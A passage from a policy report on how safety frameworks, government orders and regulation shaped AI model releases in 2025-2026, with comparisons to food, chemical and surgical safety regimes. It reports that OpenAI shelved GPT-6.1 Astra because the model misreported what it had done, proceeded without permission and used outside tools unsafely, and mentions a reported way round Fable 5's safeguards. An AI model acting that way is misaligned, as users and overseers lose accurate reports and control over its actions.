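Six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties asked the department for its evidence, its criteria and the name of the official who could restore access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had evaluated them against the same standard. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global,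 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quickly sharing information on serious weaknesses, and setting aside computing power for government research.

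Neither kind of safety document played any visible part in the suspension. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with American and British government bodies for weeks before the launch, and it considered the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market. The government disagreed and used a law that doesn't refer to safety frameworks. A government can therefore halt sales of a model within an afternoon, even when the company has followed its own safety documents.

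The order may also have affected later launches. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The arrangement was voluntary, but the developer had just seen the order's effect on a competitor.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November pause

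OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, a few weeks before its planned October launch. These were mostly about the model's own conduct, unlike the concerns about its predecessor. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

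OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Neither report identifies a document that set the bar or the person who made the final decision. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or dropped it, though the *Journal* reported that the company would concentrate on making later models safer.

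OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control, so one of its rules could have applied. But the tiers for that risk are exploratory, and OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-6.1 Astra reached one of them. It seems more likely that managers applied an unpublished standard. The decision still meant giving up a launch only weeks away and a model that was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help.

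Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had taken the broader step of pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights.

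Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He did not present any of this as a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

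In February Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause, partly because competitors might not do the same. Nine months later it paused anyway, though competitors had made no matching promise. Anthropic therefore showed more restraint than the text of version 3.0 would have led readers to expect. However, a voluntary pause is easier to end than a required one, because nobody outside the company can point to a condition that it must meet first.

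### Sorting the decisions

| Decision | What triggered it | Relevant rule | Who decided | What changed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Uncertainty about help with weapons | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic; the policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards | Required by a document, though Anthropic presents it as partly a choice |
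| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | An ordinary product launch | Voluntary reporting commitments | Google | Nothing before launch; the safety reports came later | Released despite a dispute over compliance |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | None that Anthropic cites | Anthropic | Audience | Chosen beyond the voluntary policy |
| Claude Fable 5, suspended June 2026 | A reported way round its safeguards | Export control law | US Commerce Department | Availability, then safeguards | Ordered by the government; neither kind of document applied |
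| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI; the framework names the chief executive or a designee | Pace of development, safeguards, access to cyber functions | Required by a document, with details chosen by managers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | None that OpenAI cites | OpenAI | Planned launch shelved | Chosen beyond the documents |
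| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | No specific incident | None that Anthropic cites | Anthropic, announced by its chief executive | Release and training dates | Chosen beyond the documents |

Some decisions fit more than one category. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it said the Preparedness Framework required, but the Midas Project later accused it of not publishing the tiers that its compliance framework calls for. The Mythos Preview decision involved both a voluntary restriction on access and an alleged missed deadline. A company can restrict access more than its rules require and still disclose information late or incompletely, perhaps because different staff handle access and disclosure.

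When companies say a document required them to act, they mostly added safeguards to a model and then sold it. Managers or, with Fable 5, the government made the decisions to withhold a model from the public altogether. With so few cases, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. It is also what one would expect when policies make release depend on whether safeguards reduce a risk enough, since a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to keep building safeguards until it can conclude that they do.

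### Did the documents cause the decisions?

A release decision can match a rule even if the rule didn't cause it. The strongest evidence that a rule mattered would be a company that set a launch date, found that a rule prevented the launch, and accepted a costly delay when its managers would otherwise have gone ahead. None of these cases fully fits that description. A clear rule applied to Opus 4, but there was no known delay. OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra and delayed it at a real cost, but no known rule required this. GPT-6 Astra comes closest because a rule applied and OpenAI slowed the release, but nobody outside the company can tell how long the delay was without knowing the original launch date.

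The speed of OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra is a point in favour of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told the public about a possible serious danger in the unreleased product within a day of concluding that it could not rule the danger out. A company without a defined threshold could have discussed the results for weeks, with no agreed term for what it had found.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests the opposite. If OpenAI's managers were willing to shelve the model in September without citing a rule, they might well have restricted its predecessor without a rule too. The Hugging Face attack and the attention of regulators had given them strong reasons to be careful that summer. The framework probably affected how OpenAI classified and described the danger more than whether the company responded.

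Documents can also influence decisions indirectly, by making a company look for problems. Anthropic tests its models for cyber capability under its compliance framework. If those tests helped convince managers that Mythos Preview was dangerous, the framework contributed to the restriction without requiring it. The same could be true of the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. But companies also have commercial reasons to test for these problems, and they rarely explain why they run a particular test.

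This indirect influence may be the more important kind, and SB 53 largely depends on it. It is also harder to prove, because doing so would require knowing what managers would have overlooked without the tests.

Release decisions can also shape the policies that govern them. Anthropic interpreted its weapons threshold narrowly for Mythos Preview and then changed the wording. OpenAI set out the safeguards for a Critical model when it had one to release. Both decisions would appear to comply very well with the later texts, but partly because the companies had written those texts to fit. A fair comparison has to use the version in force on the day of the decision.

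### Self-reporting, missing cases and mixed motives

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI ran the tests that led to its August announcement about Astra, and Anthropic chose which findings about Mythos Preview to publish. Anthropic's system card is unusually frank. It reports that the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, that the company relied increasingly on subjective judgement, and that, late in the evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. This frankness makes the account more credible, but outsiders still can't check it.

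A company's tests can also change between models. On 22 September, six days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. The update may have been routine. But the law doesn't require a company to report on a model it never deploys, so outsiders may never see how much worse the shelved model was. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview despite its limited release, and OpenAI could do something similar for a model it withholds.

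The seven decisions are also a biased sample, because each attracted attention. Many other models launched in these two years without a public dispute. Some may have avoided one because staff followed the rules, and others because nobody looked closely. These seven cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often a framework or policy changes a release.

Models that nobody proposed to release are even harder to count. If engineers know that a certain kind of model would fail the safety review, they may never train it, so the policy has a large effect but leaves no trace. A company may also keep a model internal because it is more valuable there. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than their public ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company held a model back for safety or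 to speed up research.

In every voluntary case, the company may have had commercial motives as well as safety reasons. An agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to avoid angry customers and lawsuits. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview can save scarce computing capacity and build goodwill with large customers. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic capped subscribers' use of it and soon charged separately for it, which suggests that models of this class are expensive to run.

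Anthropic's November pause came 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved the price, and Amodei described the delays as costly. If the pause reassured investors, it is weaker evidence of what the company would give up for safety than a pause that worried them would be. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives could put commercial interests first, according to the Axios report. Anthropic replied that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future launches.

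The companies could make later cases easier to judge at little expense. When testing begins, OpenAI, for example, could record the planned release date, the rule it expects to apply, and the result that would stop the launch. An auditor could later compare that record with what happened. The record could stay confidential until after the decision, so competitors would learn nothing useful from it. It would have to cover models that the company withholds as well as those it releases, since a safety rule would have its largest effect when it stopped a launch.

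## Releases delayed or withheld in Europe because of regulation

AI companies sometimes release a model in the United States before Europe, and these delays give a rough indication of how regulation affects releases. The company, the model and its dangers are the same in both places, so a late European launch must have some local cause. That cause may be a law, but it may also be a shortage of servers, missing language support or a decision to serve the home market first.

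The fullest count of delayed and withheld releases is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers identified models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

### How often models arrived late

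About 11% of the releases (roughly 41) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% (roughly 26) for the UK. The researchers examined the causes of 68 cases, which is close to the sum of the two, so they seem to have counted each region separately. A model that was late in both would then appear twice.

These percentages count delayed and unreleased models together and give a minor model the same weight as a leading one. GovAI therefore also tracked whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. British users never had to wait for the top model. EU users waited once, when the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but Anthropic released the API, which developers use to build applications, in Europe and the United States at the same time.

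Meta had the highest rate of any company, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The other three companies' combined EU rate must therefore have been below the 11% average.

Delays generally became less common over time. GovAI suggests this was because companies built up their compliance departments and had more commercial reason to launch everywhere, while regulators clarified how data protection law applies to these models. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 arrived late in either the EU or the UK. Some models went only to selected organisations during those months, but this was because of the companies' own access programmes.

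The count of delayed or withheld releases is probably more reliable than the explanations for them. GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and its report has not gone through formal peer review. Public explanations also come mostly from the companies, which may find it convenient to blame regulators when a product is unfinished.

### Data protection, competition law and capacity

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three fall in neither group. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data.

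In 2024, Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn all delayed or suspended plans to launch generative AI models in the EU because of inquiries into their training practices. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner is their lead regulator in the EU. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), the commissioner acted on a complaint from the privacy group noyb, and in September opened an inquiry into Google's use of Europeans' data to develop its PaLM 2 model.

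Those inquiries concerned a model's training data, not what the model might help someone do, so whether a model faced one did not depend on how dangerous it was. Most of the delays in GovAI's count are therefore evidence that law can change a release date, but not that safety law has done so.

GovAI found greater barriers for images, audio and real-time video than for text, perhaps because faces and voices easily identify people. In January 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, which Fortune (2025) attributed to Europe's legal landscape.

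Competition law has affected a different kind of product. In September 2026 Apple launched Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, but withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. European users can run it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to a Mac as much as to an iPhone, so neither explains this difference well.

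Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competing services, for its decision to withhold Siri AI in Europe. It claims that regulators want it to give every AI system almost unlimited access to users' devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases without constant supervision. The European Commission replied that the decision was Apple's alone. Both accounts can be true, since the law sets a condition that Apple has so far chosen not to meet.

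SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?* reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks Apple is holding back the update so that frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission, and that he considers a wait of about five months the best case. When Google, Apple and Meta postponed European launches in 2024, CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, reported that many European policymakers similarly believed the companies were doing it to make a political point.

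Capacity limits can be hard to separate from the effects of law. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems. European buyers faced a second limit because Astra had no EU data zone, which would have kept their data within the region, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*. The missing data zone was a limit on what OpenAI could supply, but European privacy rules are one reason customers ask for one.

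### What the British comparison can isolate

The UK has data protection law much like the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act. If a developer releases a model on time in the UK but late in the EU, the wording of data protection law can't fully explain the difference, and the AI Act may appear to be the cause.

Blaming the AI Act for these delays would usually be a mistake, because GovAI's study covers eight years and the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months. GovAI thinks the gap between 11% and 7% more likely reflects tougher enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how that law applies to AI. With Meta's assistant, much the same data protection law produced different results in the UK and the EU because different officials enforced it. Meta resumed its British launch plans after talks with the UK regulator, whereas the chatbots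 it had built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

The two markets also differ in whether the Digital Markets Act applies and in how many languages a company has to support. A single delayed model isn't enough to tell which difference caused the delay. A change over time would be more informative. If the AI Act were holding models back, the gap between the EU and the UK should have widened after August 2025, when the Act's duties for these models began. In early 2026, GovAI found no gap for publicly released models.

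Some delays don't follow the EU's borders. OpenAI announced dots, its always-on AI assistants, in late September 2026, mostly for customers on its more expensive plans in selected countries outside the EU. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including those in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). The AI Act can't be the direct reason for any wait in the UK or Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Plus subscribers in the United States also had to wait, so part of the delay looks like an ordinary staged launch.

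| Product | EU | UK | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 71 days late | On time | A cause specific to the EU, but before the AI Act's duties began |
| Meta's AI assistant | 18 months late | Launch plans resumed after talks with the regulator | Similar data protection law, enforced differently |
| Sora | Unavailable in January 2025 | Unavailable in January 2025 | A cause common to both, perhaps data protection law |
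| Siri AI on iPhones | Withheld | Available | The Digital Markets Act, and Apple's response to it |
| OpenAI's dots | Included on 2 December 2026 | Included on 2 December 2026 | A staged launch, perhaps with legal causes as well |

### Has the EU's safety code delayed a model?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, the law behind the Code of Practice, had delayed or blocked any release up to May 2026. But the Commission could not yet issue fines, and the researchers warned that enforcement might create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

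In late August 2026, weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, Arab48 (2026) reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

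No developer appears to have attributed a delay since then to the code's safety duties. The most likely candidates are the new assistants. Meta launched Muse on 8 September and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, but neither had reached European consumers by early December. In Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, attributed delays of this kind to European technology laws. But those laws cover data protection, interoperability and AI, and an assistant that reads someone's messages and acts for them could raise problems under all three. The delays also concern products built on models, and a company can sell the underlying model in Europe while holding back the assistant.

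US restrictions have also contributed to gaps in European access to models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed it. The two sides had argued over the terms, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1.

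Britain's AI Security Institute also had no access to the model when it came out. Its director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House also asked both companies to keep their September models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A restriction that affects British and EU testers alike is unlikely to come from EU law. GovAI had suggested in June that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

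The code would most plausibly delay a model in every country at once, and a comparison between countries would not detect that delay. If a developer spends three extra weeks on the European risk assessment and then launches everywhere on the same day, the code has delayed the model by three weeks, but the gap between the United States and Europe is zero. Companies have good reasons to launch everywhere at once, since one launch is simpler than two and much of the same testing can support the reports that American states require. A developer that discovered a serious danger would also have little reason to withhold the model only in Europe, because the danger would be the same elsewhere.

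A delay limited to Europe is therefore more likely to reflect legal uncertainty or the cost of compliance than an alarming test result. The code's grace period for the full model report also makes a short European delay easier to avoid.

Worldwide delays would be difficult to detect from outside. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers make important choices about what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If developers also recorded how each choice affected the launch date, the AI Office could begin to see whether the code had delayed their releases.

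### A cost to users, or a rule taken seriously

Losing access to a model puts people at a disadvantage. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, wants policymakers to weigh delayed access when they design AI rules, as Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Regulation can also reduce what a product does without delaying its release. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, one-third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes.

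Delay can even make people less safe. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, saw Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to defenders first as a possible model for responsible release. But European defenders gain little while they wait for access, and attackers may be building their own tools in the meantime.

Supporters of the rules think regulation should cause some delay. Consumer and privacy groups such as BEUC and noyb argue that developers must make products that respect customers' safety and privacy. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Europe wants the newest models but won't lower its safety standards, and that companies must prove their services are safe, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. A company that gives up months of European revenue clearly believes the rule has consequences, but the same can't be said of many promises in voluntary safety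 policies.

But a company can believe that a rule has consequences without acting on the rule's purpose. What the company did during the delay matters most. If it stopped using people's private posts for training, or gave them a workable way to refuse, European users benefited from the wait. If it launched the same product once its lawyers felt more confident, the delay gave the company legal certainty and little protection to anyone else. Both kinds of delay would count equally toward GovAI's 11%.

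## Measured effects of required plans and safety policies in other industries

Seven release decisions are too few to show how much a safety document changes what a company does. Older industries provide better evidence, because researchers have measured pollution, contamination and deaths across thousands of chemical plants, food processors and hospitals working under required plans or voluntary codes. Some of these plans and codes seem to have worked well, while others had no detectable effect. In one well-known programme, the firms that signed up improved more slowly than those that didn't.

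### Laws that make firms write the plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave that name to laws that require a firm to write its own plan for meeting a public goal. A conventional rule might require a factory that uses a toxic solvent to install a certain filter or keep its fumes below a limit. A management-based rule would require the factory to study where the solvent escapes, decide what to do about it and write down its decision. SB 53 takes this approach by requiring AI developers to write and follow their own frameworks.

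Food safety law shows how detailed such a duty can be. American meat inspectors traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant must list the possible hazards at every stage and find the points where it can remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level. At each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often staff will check it. If a batch misses the limit, the plant must find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep any contaminated food off the market. The plant chooses the limits and methods itself, but inspectors can read its records.

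Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits problems where the regulator can't easily measure the harm and the firms differ too much for a single technical fix. Laboratory tests for bacteria take time, and some meat has to ship before the results arrive. Even in a trade as narrow as fruit juice, no two processors use the same ingredients, technique and facilities, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A firm usually knows its own hazards better than an inspector does, but it may have little reason to look for them.

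Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with arithmetic. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million, and that otherwise it will find nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected gain falls by $200,000, to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

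A law that only enforces the plans firms choose to write can therefore discourage planning. Even if the law also requires planning, firms still have a reason to leave out findings that would be expensive to act on. The regulator has to be able to judge whether a firm looked for problems properly, as well as whether it followed its plan.

Requiring a firm to plan can be enough when the firm would profit from acting on what it finds but wouldn't have paid to look. Massachusetts relied on this idea when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less. The state doesn't require them to carry out the plans, and it keeps the plans secret. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure would include a facility that completed one cheap project and shelved ten expensive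 ones.

### How a plan can fail to change anything

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the main danger long before these laws spread. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those structures from interfering with daily work. They called this decoupling. It needn't involve deceit, since a school or hospital may need the formal policy to keep its funding and reputation while its staff still need to get their work done.

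Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't do what the policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its goal. For example, a hospital that requires hand-washing has policy–practice decoupling if nurses skip it, and means–ends decoupling if everyone washes but the infections come from contaminated equipment.

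Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance. The distinction matters when measuring whether a document works, because an auditor who checks whether staff followed the procedure will catch the skipped hand-washing but miss the contaminated equipment. The audit may also make things worse if preparing for it takes time away from looking for the source of the infections. Only a measure of the outcome, such as the infection rate, would reveal the problem.

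### Pollution-prevention plans

The best evidence that required plans can work comes from American state laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws that made industrial plants review their processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those subject to such a law with those that weren't.

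Plants under the laws cut their total toxic releases by more than similar plants elsewhere, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds when she presented the research at a Harvard conference. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much a typical plant released. Weight is also a poor measure of danger, since a small quantity of one chemical can do more harm than a large quantity of another.

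The finding about source reduction makes the result more believable because it suggests how the plans worked. Between 1991 and 2021, more than 23,000 facilities reported 470,000 source-reduction activities, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separately estimated that the average project cut releases by 16% in its first year, after accounting for changes in production, outsourcing and new regulations. If planning laws led plants to start more of these projects, we would expect releases to fall.

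The main weakness of Bennear's study is that the plants reported their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database. A plant must report a chemical only when its use of that chemical passes a threshold, so a plant that dropped just below the threshold would seem to have eliminated its releases. Bennear checked for this by testing whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. But a planning law could also change how carefully a plant measures its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an economics paper on similar plans, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

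Comparing plants across states is a much better way to judge a law's effect than looking at one state alone. Massachusetts said its law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and for an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also beat the national average on emissions without a comparable law, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

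### Food poisoning and chemical accidents

In the early years of HACCP, contamination fell even though most of the plans that regulators examined were defective. The USDA sampled meat before and after plants adopted the system and found that *Salmonella* had become about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Nationally, the combined incidence of seven bacterial foodborne infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the USDA also reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44 of them. Forty-two plants hadn't finished analysing their hazards.

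An incomplete plan may still be much better than none, if the plant dealt with its most obvious hazards first. But the USDA had no comparison group of plants without HACCP, and under the same rules it also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested for it, which gave plants a direct reason to reduce contamination regardless of their plans. The 47 plants were also just under 1% of those the department inspects, and may not have been typical.

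The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and that both industry and unions supported the rules. But it is harder to credit the rules with that decline because neither existed for at least five of those ten years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its rule in 1992, and the EPA followed with a similar one in 1996.

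### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also wrote rules for itself. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% ten years earlier. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careless firm could damage the reputation of a careful one. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members accounted for most of the industry's output, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

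The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

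King and Lenox tested two theories about such a programme. Optimists thought it could work without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new values would spread through the companies, and members would teach one another useful techniques. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen. Pessimists expected poor performers to join for the good name and then do little. They also thought membership could hide careless firms, because outsiders who might otherwise have told them apart from careful ones would see the same code at both.

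King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with non-members, using the toxic releases that chemical plants reported in the late 1980s and the first half of the 1990s. They found no sign that the program had made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

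Because companies chose whether to join, the study can't fully separate the programme's effect from existing differences between members and non-members. Members might have done even worse without the programme. Non-members could also have copied the published codes, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups even if the codes were useful. These possibilities are reasonable grounds for doubting that the programme slowed anyone down, but they offer less support for the claim that it sped members up.

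In 2002, the programme's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later required members to have their Responsible Care systems verified externally. This fixed one of the faults that King and Lenox identified, but it doesn't show that the new version worked.

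The nuclear power industry took a different approach from the start, with its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspecting plants itself. The institute twice chose to disclose its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. An industry body can therefore enforce its standards strictly if it is willing to report a member to the government, though nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to police one another.

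### Certified and self-policing firms

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, resembles Responsible Care. It is voluntary, and a facility sets its own goals, assesses its progress and corrects problems without having to reach any particular level of performance. But a facility that wants a certificate has to pass an audit by an outside firm.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek a certificate, so they modelled the decision to join as well as its effect. This helps correct for that difference, but the correction is only as good as the model. They suggest that a certificate with a good reputation gives managers a reason to spend money they otherwise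 wouldn't. The audits may help protect that reputation, because a certificate that facilities could award themselves would soon be worth little.

Customers sometimes require their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems, as Ford and General Motors did in 1999. Richard Andrews and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities and compared those that had adopted a system because a customer required it with those that had neither a system nor such a requirement. Managers at the facilities with systems reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but no significant difference in other areas. The survey relied on managers' own accounts, and those who had worked to install a system may be inclined to think it helped.

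Participants' results can also mislead when they include improvements made before the programme began. In 1998, about 300 metal-finishing firms joined an EPA programme that asked them to improve their management and go beyond what the law required. The firms showed substantial progress against their 1992 levels, but Jason Scott Johnston, who studied the programme, found that much of that progress came before 1998 and judged the programme's own effect limited at best.

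In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when a promise of self-regulation leads to better conduct. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. They found that these facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and much less likely to follow through if they had a history of poor compliance.

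Surprisingly, facilities in the study followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. One explanation is that managers who volunteer are more interested in complying than managers who promise in order to end a threat. This finding doesn't make inspection unnecessary, and Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation can't replace conventional enforcement. Because regulators choose which facilities to watch closely, those facilities may also have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture.

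### The surgical checklist

The sharpest contrast is in surgery, where researchers studied much the same short checklist in two settings and got very different results. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. Before the first incision, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the surgical site, and checks whether antibiotics have been given. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or instrument inside.

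In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in places as varied as Seattle, London, New Delhi and a rural district of Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

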